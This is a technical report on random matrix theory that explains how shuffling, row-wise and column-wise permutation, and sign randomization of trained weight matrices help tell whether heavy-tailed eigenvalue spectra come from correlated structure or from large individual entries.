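# Shuffling the entries of trained weight matrices to test where heavy-tailed spectra come from

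## Weight spectra, heavy tails and the shuffling control

A neural network stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. These numbers are random before training. One way to see how training changes them is to compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Trained matrices often have a few singular values far larger than those of a random matrix of the same size, or a heavy tail of large values that become rarer only gradually as their size increases.

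Researchers have usually taken heavy-tailed spectra as a trace of learning, in which many weights become correlated, each contributing a little to a common pattern. But a handful of extreme weights can also produce large singular values without any such pattern. The shuffling control distinguishes these causes by putting the same weights back into the matrix in random order and recomputing the singular values. Because shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights, any feature of the spectrum that depends only on their sizes remains, while those that depend on the arrangement disappear.

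### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Let W be a weight matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and let Q = N/M. The singular value decomposition expresses W as a sum of M rank-one matrices. Each entry of a rank-one matrix is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. For each matrix in the sum, the row numbers and the column numbers, each scaled to unit length, are the singular vectors, and the singular value is the factor that multiplies their products.

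Random matrix theory describes the spectra of large random matrices, usually in terms of X = (1/N) WᵀW. The M eigenvalues of X are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Their distribution is the empirical spectral density (ESD), which for a real layer is a histogram of M numbers.

To recognize structure in an ESD one needs to know what noise looks like. Suppose the entries of W are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Each diagonal entry of X is then close to σ² and each off-diagonal entry is close to zero, so one might expect all the eigenvalues to sit near σ². They do not. With 1000 rows, 250 columns and unit variance, the off-diagonal entries are only about 0.03 in size, but there are 31,125 pairs of columns, and together these small accidental overlaps spread the eigenvalues widely. The Marchenko-Pastur (MP) law gives the shape that results as N and M grow with Q fixed:

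ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ, for λ between λ₋ and λ₊,

with no density outside that range. The two ends are λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)², and the upper one, λ₊, is the bulk edge. For the 1000 by 250 matrix the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25. Nothing here requires a bell curve. As Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Staircase phase transitions for the extreme eigenvalues of heavy-tailed sample correlation matrices*, recall in their review of the theory, the law holds for independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and finite variance.

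The largest eigenvalue of a finite random matrix fluctuates near the edge from one draw to the next. For light-tailed entries, the fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, and their typical size is λ₊^(2/3) M^(−2/3) / √Q, or about 0.02 for the 1000 by 250 matrix. An eigenvalue of 2.27 is therefore within the expected fluctuation for that matrix, but an eigenvalue of 3 is far outside it. An eigenvalue that lies further beyond the edge than these fluctuations can explain is called an outlier, or spike.

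### The claim about large trained networks

The best-known interpretation of trained spectra comes from *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021), which compared the ESDs of older and newer networks with the MP law. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a digit-recognition network from 1998. In a layer of 2450 by 500 weights, the MP law fitted the bulk of the eigenvalues well up to about 3.5, and a few clear spikes lay between 5 and 25.

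The spectrum of the first large fully connected layer in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, however, had no visible edge. The bulk decayed gradually into a tail that reached about 30. Martin and Mahoney fitted such tails with a power law, ρ(λ) ∼ λ^(−α), where a smaller spectral exponent α means a heavier tail. AlexNet's three fully connected layers had exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Across 24 layers from image models and 82 from language models, more than 80% of the exponents fell between 2 and 4.

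Martin and Mahoney named the phenomenon heavy-tailed self-regularization. Regularization is whatever keeps a model from fitting the noise in its training data, and engineers often impose it with a penalty on large weights. They argue that training also regularizes a model when nobody imposes it. In their view, training builds up correlations among the weights at every scale, until no cut-off separates signal from noise. In a scaled-down AlexNet, they moved the spectrum from nearly random to heavy-tailed by reducing the batch size alone, from 500 examples per training step to 2, and test accuracy improved as the batch size fell.

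The exponent then became a measure of quality. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) links smaller exponents to better generalization, or performance on data outside the training set. The most recent statement of the theory, *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026), puts the optimum near α = 2 and treats lower values as a warning of overfitting. It also shows exponents for the layers of recent language models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B.

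These power laws may not be exact. The fits cover only a limited window of eigenvalues, and Martin and Mahoney say the estimator works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. In several layers of the VGG image models, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted better than a pure one. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, point out that other distributions, such as log-normals, can be empirically indistinguishable from power laws. These doubts matter less for the shuffling test, because a long tail of eigenvalues beyond the bulk edge needs explaining whether or not it follows a power law.

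### Heavy-tailed spectra and heavy-tailed entries

The literature uses "heavy-tailed" for two distributions that are easy to confuse. One is the ESD, the distribution of the M eigenvalues. The other is the entry distribution, the distribution of all NM weights regardless of position. The entry distribution has tail index μ if the probability that an entry exceeds t in absolute value shrinks like t^(−μ) for large t.

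A heavy-tailed entry distribution can produce a heavy-tailed ESD even when the entries are independent. An entry w that is much larger in magnitude than the others in its row and column adds an eigenvalue of roughly w²/N. That eigenvalue exceeds λ when |w| exceeds √(Nλ), which happens with probability proportional to λ^(−μ/2). The density of such eigenvalues therefore falls like λ^(−(1+μ/2)), so α = 1 + μ/2.

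Martin and Mahoney use this kind of matrix as their model of a well-trained layer. They borrow the idea from statistical physics, where researchers commonly model a strongly correlated system as a random one with heavy-tailed parts because the two behave similarly at large scales. For the last layer of AlexNet, they drew a random matrix of the same aspect ratio with independent entries from a Pareto distribution (the textbook power law) with μ = 2.5, and plotted its ESD over the real one. The curves looked alike, but the exponents agreed less well, since μ = 2.5 should give α = 2.25 and the fitted value was 3.02. Martin and Mahoney attribute such gaps to the finite size of the matrices.

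Finite size also matters when μ is above 2. The entries then have finite variance, so the MP law still holds in the limit, and the tail contains a vanishing share of the eigenvalues. For independent entries, the theorem that Li and colleagues cite rules out the power-law limit that Martin and Mahoney list for μ between 2 and 4. But when μ is below 4, the fourth moment of the entries is infinite, so the top eigenvalue no longer settles at the bulk edge and depends on individual large entries instead. In matrices the size of real layers, the resulting tail can be long and easy to see.

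Martin and Mahoney do not mean the Pareto model as a literal description of the weights. They write that a heavy-tailed ESD need not mean heavy-tailed entries, and that they posit the heavy-tailed distribution as a model of a strongly correlated matrix. If the entries did follow a Pareto distribution with μ = 2.5, the largest of the roughly four million in AlexNet's last layer would typically be around 200 standard deviations from zero. Later papers distinguish the spectrum from the entries more firmly. Hodgkinson and colleagues state as an empirical fact that the spectra of trained weight matrices are heavy-tailed and the elements are not, and for that reason they discount independent heavy-tailed entries as an explanation. Martin calls the universality "spectral, not elementwise", and adds that the entries are generally not heavy-tailed unless the layer is overfit. That exception leaves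 open the possibility that large entries contribute to the heavy-tailed spectra of some layers.

Even so, the two meanings are easy to confuse. *Spectral Superposition* (2026), summarizing Martin and Mahoney's work, describes the departure of the ESD from the MP law with a formula for the distribution of the entries W_ij. Theories of training add another meaning. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, prove that gradient descent on random batches can give the parameters a power-law distribution, because each step multiplies the current weights by a random factor. Their result concerns how far the parameters stray over a long run with fixed settings. It does not by itself give the histogram of entries in one trained matrix, let alone the matrix's spectrum.

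### Two matrices with the same top eigenvalue

A constructed example shows why the spectrum alone cannot identify the cause, and how shuffling the entries can. The example starts with the 1000 by 250 matrix of unit-variance Gaussian noise, whose bulk edge is 2.25, and adds a rank-one pattern of strength 60 in two ways.

In matrix A, every row and every column has a random sign. Each entry is raised by 0.12 if its row and column signs agree and lowered by 0.12 if they differ. The squares of these 250,000 shifts add up to 60². The pattern can't be detected from any single entry, since the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the shifts raise the overall standard deviation only to about 1.007.

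Matrix B is made by adding 60 to a single entry. This addition is also a rank-one pattern of strength 60, but it is confined to one row and one column.

Both matrices have a top eigenvalue near 4.9. In matrix A, multiply each column by its sign, add up each row and divide by √250. The 250 shifts in a row now all point the same way and contribute 0.12 × √250, or about 1.9, on top of noise of size 1. The mean square of these row totals is about 1 + 1.9² = 4.6, and the top eigenvalue must be at least that large. In matrix B, look at the column that holds the big entry. The mean square of its 1000 entries is about 1 from the noise plus 60²/1000 from the big entry, which is 4.6 again. The true top eigenvalue lies somewhat higher, because the best direction also picks up a little favourable noise. Martin and Mahoney give the formula for an added rank-one pattern of strength s:

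λ = σ²(1/Q + s²/N)(1 + N/s²),

which applies above a threshold strength, about 22 for this shape, and yields 4.92 for s = 60. Only the strength appears in the formula. Where the pattern sits makes no difference.

A global shuffle randomly permutes all 250,000 entries. Matrix A keeps the same entries, but the shifts of 0.12 no longer match any assignment of signs to rows and columns, and they largely cancel within each row. The shuffled matrix behaves like noise with a variance of 1.014, so its top eigenvalue falls to about 2.28, the bulk edge for that variance. In matrix B, the shuffle moves the entry near 60 to another cell, and the other entries were already noise, so the top eigenvalue stays near 4.9.

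The random signs in matrix A are essential. If the pattern had added 0.12 to every entry, the entries would have had a mean of 0.12. Shuffling doesn't change the mean, so the eigenvalue near 4.9 would have survived even though no single entry was large.

The same reasoning applies to a whole tail as to a single spike. If correlations among many modest entries produce a heavy-tailed ESD, a global shuffle should reduce it to an MP bulk. If independent Pareto entries produce it, the shuffle has no statistically important effect, because those entries were already in random order. Martin and Mahoney use a random matrix of the second kind to model a matrix they believe is correlated. The two matrices can have similar ESDs, but they should respond differently to a shuffle.

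The shuffled ESD shows directly, against a known edge, whether a layer's large entries are large or numerous enough to change the spectrum. A histogram of the weights is simpler and would be enough for matrix B, but it does not show this for real layers, which may contain entries that are fairly large without being extreme. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, make a related case for preferring the shuffled ESD to summary statistics such as kurtosis, which have no established threshold for harmful overfitting. They also study the outliers that remain after shuffling, which they call correlation traps, in their own right.

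Shuffling was first used in this literature to calibrate comparisons with the MP law. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, the first version of their paper, Martin and Mahoney (2018) shuffled weight matrices to see how far a noise matrix of a given finite size deviates from the limiting law. They also used the shuffled ESD to set a baseline for the noise variance, because large spikes can distort the estimate obtained by fitting the MP law to the original spectrum. They expected the shuffled spectrum to follow the MP law with a crisp edge, and it did in the layer they illustrated, from their scaled-down AlexNet. They considered the method relatively easy to apply to matrices that were close to random or had a few separate spikes, but warned that it was much more complicated for heavy-tailed matrices, where finite-size effects are larger.

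## How large an entry must be to change the spectrum

Matrix B kept its top eigenvalue through the shuffle because one of its entries was about 60 standard deviations from zero. An entry of 4 standard deviations would have had no effect, since a Gaussian matrix of the same dimensions already contains several that large. The size at which a single weight begins to push an eigenvalue out of the bulk lies somewhere between these two values. Knowing that threshold, one can judge from a layer's largest weights whether its shuffled spectrum should have an outlier.

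### A bound from a single column

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, prove that one sufficiently large entry guarantees an outlier after any shuffle. The proof uses the Rayleigh quotient: for any vector x of length one, xᵀXx cannot exceed the top eigenvalue of X. Suppose the entry a sits in column c, and let x have a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Then xᵀXx is the sum of the squares in column c, divided by N, and so

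λ_max ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ W_ic² ≥ a²/N.

The inequality holds for every matrix, random or not. A shuffle may move a to another column, but it cannot change its size, so the bound a²/N survives every shuffle. It exceeds the bulk edge σ²(1 + Q^(−1/2))² when

|a| > σ(√N + √M).

For a 1000 by 250 matrix the right-hand side is 31.6 + 15.8, or about 47 standard deviations.

The condition is sufficient, but much smaller entries can also produce an outlier. The last step of the proof discards the other 999 entries in the column, whose squares add about σ² to the bound. Keeping them lowers the required size from 47 to about 35 standard deviations. Even that is too high, because a vector x that points mostly at column c, with small amounts on other columns chosen to fit the noise, gives a larger value of xᵀXx.

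### The exact threshold

Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, use a self-consistency argument to find the best vector. They work through the argument for symmetric matrices and state the result for rectangular ones. The rectangular case follows, with all weights measured in units of σ.

Let an entry of size s sit in row r and column c of a noise matrix. Let τ be the top singular value, with singular vectors u (one coordinate per row) and v (one per column), so that Wv = τu and Wᵀu = τv. Row r of the first equation reads

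τu_r = s·v_c + (the sum of W_rj v_j over the other columns j).

The sum looks like noise that should average to zero, but it does not. By the second equation, each v_j contains a small term proportional to W_rj u_r. Multiplying by W_rj again gives a square, and the squares add up. The noise therefore returns a multiple of u_r, which can be written as A·u_r. Column c receives a similar contribution B·v_c from the other rows. The two equations become

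(τ − A)u_r = s·v_c and (τ − B)v_c = s·u_r,

which together require (τ − A)(τ − B) = s². The other rows and columns feel the same feedback from the noise, so in a large matrix A = M/(τ − B) and B = N/(τ − A). Solving for τ gives τ² = (s² + N)(s² + M)/s². Dividing by N and restoring σ gives the position of the outlier:

λ = σ²(s²/N + 1 + 1/Q + M/s²).

Multiplying out the formula from the previous section gives four terms. For s = 60 in the 1000 by 250 matrix, they are 3.6 (the single-entry bound), 1 (from the rest of the column), 0.25 (from the rest of the row) and 0.07 (what remains of the feedback), which add up to 4.92.

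Subtracting the bulk edge leaves a perfect square:

λ − λ₊ = σ²(s/√N − √M/s)².

The gap closes when s² = √(NM), so an entry must exceed σ(NM)^(1/4) to produce an outlier, which is 22.4 standard deviations for the 1000 by 250 matrix. For smaller s, the algebra again gives a value above the edge, but no eigenvalue corresponds to it, because the argument assumes that the singular vectors keep a sizeable coordinate on row r and column c. Below the threshold they do not, and the top eigenvalue stays at the edge.

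This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, named after the mathematicians who proved it for covariance matrices in 2005. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) prove the version needed here, for a fixed low-rank matrix added to Gaussian noise. As the dimensions grow, the top singular value converges to the position given above if the strength of the added matrix exceeds the threshold, and to the bulk edge otherwise. Rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so a pattern confined to one entry has the same threshold as one spread over the whole matrix.

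For other kinds of noise, their theorem applies only when the added pattern points in a random, spread-out direction, so it does not cover a single large entry. Biroli and colleagues' argument does not need this condition, though it is a physicist's derivation rather than a proof. In their simulations of symmetric matrices with power-law entries, the top eigenvalue followed the predicted curve as the largest entry varied.

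In a finite matrix, an entry must be somewhat above the threshold to have a visible effect. For an entry of 25 standard deviations, the predicted eigenvalue of the 1000 by 250 matrix is 2.275, only 0.025 above the edge and about the size of an ordinary fluctuation. For an entry of 30 standard deviations, it is 2.43, well above the edge. The single-entry bound for this larger entry is only 0.9, so relying on it would lead to the wrong conclusion that the entry could not explain the outlier.

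In a remark after the theorem, Prakash and Martin confuse the strength a rank-one pattern needs to separate from noise with the place where its eigenvalue appears. They write that the pattern separates "precisely when" its squared strength, divided by N, equals the bulk edge. In the 1000 by 250 example, that would put the threshold at 2.25, but the true value is 0.5. At the threshold the eigenvalue does appear at the bulk edge, but the surrounding noise supplies most of its size. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which is only that the larger value is enough for separation. In their later paper on detecting overfitting, they state the transition and the edge separately and correctly, for a related covariance model.

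The ratio of the two sizes is Q^(1/4) + Q^(−1/4). It equals 2 for a square matrix and grows slowly as the matrix becomes more elongated, so the single-entry bound always asks for an entry at least twice as large as necessary. For the three fully connected layers of AlexNet the sizes, in standard deviations, are:

| Layer | Shape | Threshold, (NM)^(1/4) | Single-entry bound, √N + √M |
|---|---|---|---|
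| First | 9216 by 4096 | 78 | 160 |
| Second | 4096 by 4096 | 64 | 128 |
| Third | 4096 by 1000 | 45 | 96 |

The largest of four million Gaussian values is typically about 5 standard deviations from zero. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier, exponential tails, it is about 11. Prakash and Martin cite work that fits Gaussian-like and Laplace-like distributions to the weights of trained image models. If a layer's weights follow either distribution, no single entry comes near the threshold.

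Overfitted layers may contain entries large enough to change the spectrum. Prakash and Martin trained a small digit classifier until its accuracy on new images collapsed, and found weights of about −14.8 and 5.7 in its first layer, which has 784 inputs and 200 outputs. Under the initialization they describe, the weights started with a standard deviation of about 0.165. If the rest of the layer kept roughly that spread, the two weights were about 90 and 34 standard deviations from zero. For a layer of this shape, the exact threshold is 20 standard deviations and the single-entry bound is 42, so the first weight passes both and the second passes only the threshold. These figures are rough because training may have changed the spread.

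The same threshold applies to a nonzero mean, the other simple feature that survives a shuffle. A mean of m adds a rank-one pattern of strength |m|√(NM), which exceeds the threshold when |m| > σ/(NM)^(1/4). For the 1000 by 250 matrix, a mean of 4.5% of the standard deviation is enough. Larger matrices need a smaller mean but a larger single entry to cross the threshold.

### Entries with a power-law tail

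A layer may have many large entries of different sizes. Suppose the entries are independent with mean zero, and the probability that one exceeds t standard deviations falls like t^(−μ). The largest of the NM entries is then of order (NM)^(1/μ) standard deviations, and it must exceed a threshold of (NM)^(1/4) to change the spectrum. The outcome therefore changes at μ = 4. The expected number of entries above the threshold is proportional to (NM)^(1−μ/4), which grows with the size of the matrix if μ is below 4 and shrinks if μ is above 4.

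Counting only the entries above the threshold leaves out the many just below it, which might together change the spectrum. Biroli and colleagues conjecture that they do not, because they are scattered at random and form part of the noise. In simulations with μ = 5, the researchers kept only the matrices whose largest entry was below 95% of the threshold. The top eigenvalue of those matrices followed the Tracy–Widom distribution, as it does for light-tailed noise.

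Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, settle the question for large matrices. They prove that the top eigenvalue has Tracy–Widom fluctuations around the bulk edge if and only if

t⁴ · P(|w| > t) → 0 as t → ∞,

where w is an entry scaled to unit variance. The condition has a direct reading in terms of the threshold. Setting t = (NM)^(1/4) turns the left-hand side into NM · P(|w| > (NM)^(1/4)), which is the expected number of entries above the threshold. If that number does not tend to zero, the top eigenvalue has a lasting chance of exceeding any fixed level.

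An older condition requires the fourth moment, the average of w⁴, to be finite. This is enough for the top eigenvalue to converge to the bulk edge almost surely, and Bai, Silverstein and Yin proved that it is also necessary. Ding and Yang's condition is slightly weaker. They construct a distribution with an infinite fourth moment for which the top eigenvalue still has Tracy–Widom fluctuations. The two results are compatible because almost sure convergence concerns a whole sequence of growing matrices, and very large entries can appear infinitely often along the sequence even if the chance of one goes to zero as the matrices grow. For one layer of a given size, Ding and Yang's condition is more relevant.

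The three ranges of μ give different spectra, and one of them conflicts with the list of limits that Martin and Mahoney use in their theory:

| Tail index | Limiting bulk | Top eigenvalues | Limit listed by Martin and Mahoney |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ above 4 | MP law | Settle at the bulk edge | MP law |
| μ between 2 and 4 | MP law | Follow the largest entries | Power law, λ^(−(1+μ/2)) |
| μ below 2 | Power law, no edge | Follow the largest entries | Power law, λ^(−(1+μ/2)) |

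When the tail index μ is above 4, outliers disappear as the matrix grows, but very slowly. For μ = 5, Biroli and colleagues report that a symmetric matrix with 1000 rows had a 75% chance of containing an entry above the threshold. The expected number of such entries falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, so the matrix would need about 175,000 rows for the chance to drop to 10%. An outlier in the shuffled spectrum of a real layer therefore does not imply that μ is below 4.

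When the tail index μ is between 2 and 4, almost all the eigenvalues stay in the MP bulk, and roughly one escapes for each entry above the threshold. Biroli and colleagues give an example from finance with μ = 3 and, in this report's notation, N = 1000 and M = 500. The largest entry is about 79 standard deviations, and the top eigenvalue is about 8, compared with a bulk edge of 2.91.

The Pareto model that Martin and Mahoney compared with AlexNet's last layer has μ = 2.5. If its entries have random signs, about 40 of the four million exceed the threshold of 45 standard deviations, so about 40 of the 1000 eigenvalues should lie beyond the edge. In a matrix 100 times larger in each dimension, about 1300 of the 100,000 eigenvalues would lie beyond the edge, so their number grows while their share falls from 4% to just over 1%.

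Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, prove how the escaping eigenvalues are distributed. Let b be the size that one entry out of NM exceeds on average. For any μ below 4, the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW, divided by b², converge to a Poisson process with density proportional to x^(−(1+μ/2)). The points of a Poisson process fall independently of one another, whereas the top eigenvalues of light-tailed noise repel each other. Each of the largest eigenvalues is in effect the square of one of the largest entries. Soshnikov proved the first result of this kind, for symmetric matrices with μ below 2, in *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues of Wigner Random Matrices* (2004).

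The proof for μ below 2 starts from the same idea as Prakash and Martin's theorem. A vector that singles out the largest entry shows that the top eigenvalue is at least that entry squared. For the upper bound, Auffinger and colleagues show that two very large entries almost never share a row, and that the other entries in a row with a very large one add up to much less than it. The top eigenvalue therefore can't be much larger than the largest entry squared. For μ between 2 and 4, the small entries make up more of the total, and the proof must treat them separately.

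Martin and Mahoney's exponent is partly right in this range because, by the Poisson result, the escaping eigenvalues follow a power law with α = 1 + μ/2, even though the whole ESD does not. They partly acknowledge this below their table, noting that the number of eigenvalues beyond the edge can grow while their density goes to zero. In their simulations with μ = 1, the histogram of eigenvalues was a straight line on logarithmic axes over five powers of ten, while with μ = 3 most of the eigenvalues were confined to one or two powers of ten. The exponents they fitted to matrices with 1000 columns were close to 1 + μ/2 for μ below 2 but deviated substantially from it for μ between 2 and 4.

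After shuffling, a layer with μ between 2 and 4 should still have a recognizable MP bulk, with a sparse tail above it.

When the tail index of the entries is below 2, their variance is infinite and the MP law no longer applies. The bulk becomes a power law without an upper edge, because large entries are common enough to shape the whole spectrum. Any real layer has finitely many weights, so its variance is finite. But if its entries resemble a sample from such a distribution, a few of them dominate that variance, and the bulk edge calculated from it has little meaning.

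### Shuffled entries are exchangeable, not independent

All these theorems assume independent entries, but the entries of a shuffled matrix are not quite independent. A shuffle rearranges a fixed set of NM values, so if one cell receives the largest weight, no other cell can have it. The entries are exchangeable, meaning that every arrangement of the values is equally likely. The correlation between any two entries is −1/(NM − 1), or about −0.000004 in the 1000 by 250 matrix.

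Shuffling a weight matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries. The average eigenvalue of X is that sum divided by NM, so it also stays the same. If a shuffle lowers the largest eigenvalues, it must therefore raise others.

In *A generalization of the Lindeberg principle* (2006), Chatterjee proved that symmetric matrices with exchangeable entries have the same limiting spectrum as symmetric matrices with independent entries, under suitable conditions on the entries. Adamczak, Chafaï and Wolff proved the corresponding result for square matrices without symmetry in *Circular law for random matrices with exchangeable entries*, by reducing the problem to the random shuffle of a fixed matrix. Both theorems concern the bulk of the eigenvalues and do not give the position of a rectangular matrix's top singular value.

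The rectangular case is relevant to the shuffle because filling a matrix with independent draws is equivalent to drawing all NM values first and then placing them in random order. If a matrix of independent entries almost certainly has an MP bulk and no outlier, then so does a random shuffle of the values, for nearly every set of values the distribution is likely to produce. This argument covers a trained layer whose weights, ignoring their positions, look like a typical sample from some centred distribution with thin enough tails. It does not cover a layer with a few extreme weights that such a sample would rarely contain, but the threshold (NM)^(1/4) addresses that case. The argument also does not establish the exact Tracy–Widom distribution over the shuffles of one matrix, because that law gives probabilities between zero and one, and the argument applies only to near-certainties.

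The difference between shuffling and independent drawing matters most for the top eigenvalue of a heavy-tailed matrix. In the Poisson theorems, the largest entry varies from one matrix to the next. For μ = 3, the 90th percentile of the top eigenvalue's limiting distribution is about eight times the 10th. Shuffling one matrix keeps the value of the largest entry the same and changes only its neighbours. In matrix B this moves the top eigenvalue by roughly 0.05 around 4.9. The spread across shuffles therefore does not show how much the top eigenvalue would vary if someone trained the network again.

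Shuffles can still differ in how many outliers they produce. In the 1000 by 250 matrix, two entries of 20 standard deviations are each below the threshold of 22. If a shuffle puts them in the same row or column, they form a rank-one pattern of strength √(20² + 20²), or about 28, which is above the threshold. A given pair shares a row or column in about 0.5% of shuffles. With 20 such entries there are 190 pairs, so on average about one pair per shuffle shares a row or column.

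Prakash and Martin measured how much the number of outliers depends on whether a matrix's weights are shuffled or drawn independently with replacement. They compared the two methods at 15 checkpoints of their digit classifier, from before it generalized to after its accuracy collapsed. Before the network generalized, neither method produced any outliers. After the collapse, the shuffled matrices had an average of 33.99 outliers across the three layers, and the independently drawn ones had 33.76. Unlike a shuffle, drawing with replacement can omit the largest weight or repeat it, and this changed the largest absolute weight in the collapsed networks by 3.4% on average.

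## Choosing what the shuffle preserves

A global shuffle removes all information about the weights' original positions. This destroys correlations among the weights, but also simpler features, such as one row having larger weights than the rest, so a spike that disappears after the shuffle could have come from either. Three other controls disturb the matrix less. A row-wise shuffle permutes the entries within each row, a column-wise shuffle permutes them within each column, and sign randomization leaves the entries in place but randomizes their signs. Comparing the effects of these controls narrows down the cause of a spike.

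### What each control keeps

Each control turns a trained matrix into a random one. Over many repetitions, each entry has an expected value and a variance. The matrix of expected values can produce a spike on its own, as a nonzero mean does. The pattern of variances determines whether the MP law describes the rest of the spectrum.

After a global shuffle, every entry has the same expected value, the mean of all the weights, and the same variance. The corresponding null hypothesis is that the weights are exchangeable across the whole matrix, so their positions carry no information.

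A row-wise shuffle preserves each row's own mean and variance. The expected shuffled matrix is constant along each row, so its rank is at most one. The null hypothesis is that the order of the weights within each row carries no information, while the rows may differ from each other in any way. A column-wise shuffle does the same for columns.

After sign randomization, each entry has mean zero and variance W_ij². The null hypothesis is that, given the magnitudes, the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Independent entries satisfy this if each has a distribution symmetric about zero, even if their variances differ.

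The table lists what survives. A row's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and likewise for a column.

| Control | Entry distribution | Overall mean | Row norms | Column norms | Position of large magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shuffle | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Row-wise shuffle | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Row kept, column lost |
| Column-wise shuffle | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Column kept, row lost |
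| Sign randomization | Magnitudes only | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Like the global shuffle, the other three controls leave the average eigenvalue of X unchanged.

The row-wise shuffle needs a new permutation for every row. Applying one permutation to all the rows only reorders the columns, which leaves the singular values unchanged. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) uses this kind of permutation on the last layer of a network, where it can change the network's output while leaving each row's entries the same. Any statistic of that layer that ignores column order, including the whole spectrum, stays the same. It is easy to make this kind of mistake in NumPy, because its standard shuffle function reorders whole rows of a matrix, which also leaves the singular values unchanged.

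Since W has at least as many rows as columns, its rows correspond to inputs in some layers and to outputs in others. A researcher who compares row-wise shuffles across layers should first check that the rows correspond to the same one in each layer.

### Four toy matrices

Matrices A and B from the introductory example have the same top eigenvalue for different reasons. Two more matrices of the same size, 1000 by 250, show what the other controls add. All four start from Gaussian noise with unit variance and a bulk edge of 2.25:

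- **Matrix A** has the spread pattern of shifts of 0.12 up or down.
- **Matrix B** has 60 added to a single entry.
- **Matrix C** has 0.12 added to every entry.
- **Matrix D** has one row whose 250 entries are all multiplied by 4.

The pattern in C has the same strength as those in A and B, so its top eigenvalue is also about 4.9. For D, the single-row version of the earlier bound gives a quick estimate. The squares in the enlarged row add up to about 16 × 250 = 4000, and dividing by N shows that the top eigenvalue is at least 4. The exact position comes from the covariance model that Baik, Ben Arous and Péché studied. For a row multiplied by k it is

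λ = σ²(k²/Q + k²/(k² − 1)), provided that k² > 1 + √Q.

For k = 4 and Q = 4 this gives 5.07. The condition requires only that k exceed about 1.7. For a column the condition is k² > 1 + 1/√Q, so k must exceed about 1.2. Differences in scale that would barely show in a histogram of the weights can therefore produce a spike.

The table gives the approximate top eigenvalue after each control. A value of 2.3 means that the spike has gone.

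| Matrix | Original | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle | Sign randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, spread pattern | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B, one huge entry | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| C, constant shift | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| D, one enlarged row | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.1 |

**Matrix A** loses its spike under every control because the spike depends on agreement between signs in different rows and columns. A row-wise shuffle keeps each row's upward and downward shifts but reorders them differently in each row, so they no longer line up. A column-wise shuffle does the same within columns, and sign randomization breaks the agreement directly. In every case, the shifts then add only a little variance.

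This result depends on the signs in A being roughly balanced. If 90% of the columns had the same sign, each row would have a clearly nonzero mean, which a row-wise shuffle preserves. These row means would form a pattern of strength 0.8 × 60 = 48, above the threshold of 22.4, so a weaker spike would survive.

Matrix B keeps its spike under every control because none of them changes the magnitude of any entry. Sign randomization may make the huge entry negative, but the spike depends only on that entry's magnitude.

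**Matrix C** keeps its spike under the three permutations because none of them changes the mean. Sign randomization gives the constant shift a random sign in each entry, so the shifts cancel instead of adding up, and only the extra variance remains.

**Matrix D** keeps its spike under the row-wise shuffle because reordering the 250 entries of the enlarged row doesn't change the row's norm. Sign randomization doesn't change the norm either. A global shuffle scatters the enlarged entries over the whole matrix, and the largest is only about 12 in size, too small to produce a spike alone. A column-wise shuffle moves each enlarged entry to a random row of its own column. A row would need more than 31 of these entries to exceed the threshold, but it receives 0.25 on average.

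The last case limits what a global shuffle can show, because the shuffle removes the spike even though the entries of D are independent. The spike came from a difference in scale between rows. Prakash and Martin describe the shuffle as destroying the correlations in a matrix while preserving its magnitudes, but that description doesn't explain why this spike disappears.

The same problem arises for long tails. If the row norms of a layer vary widely, its ESD can extend far beyond the MP edge calculated from the overall variance, even when the entries are independent. A global shuffle evens out the norms and shortens the tail. This shows that the arrangement of the weights matters, but not that the weights are correlated.

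### Means and centring

Centring the matrix, which means subtracting the mean of all its entries from each one, removes the spike of matrix C before any shuffling. Prakash and Martin include layer-wise centring among their checks on the outliers they find. Centring before or after a global shuffle gives the same matrix. With sign randomization, centring has to come first, or the mean stays in the matrix as extra variance.

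Subtracting one overall mean is not always enough. Suppose the 0.12 shift is upward in half of the rows and downward in the other half. The overall mean is then about zero, but the pattern still has a strength of 60. A row-wise shuffle preserves this pattern because it is constant within each row, while the other three controls destroy it. Removing it before the shuffle requires subtracting each row's own mean.

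Even pure noise has row means that are not exactly zero. In the 1000 by 250 matrix, their standard deviation is 1/√250, or about 0.06. Together they form a rank-one matrix of strength √1000, or about 32, which is above the threshold of 22.4. They still produce no spike, because the threshold applies to a pattern added to separate noise, and these means are part of the noise itself. Row means produce a spike only if they vary by clearly more than σ/√M.

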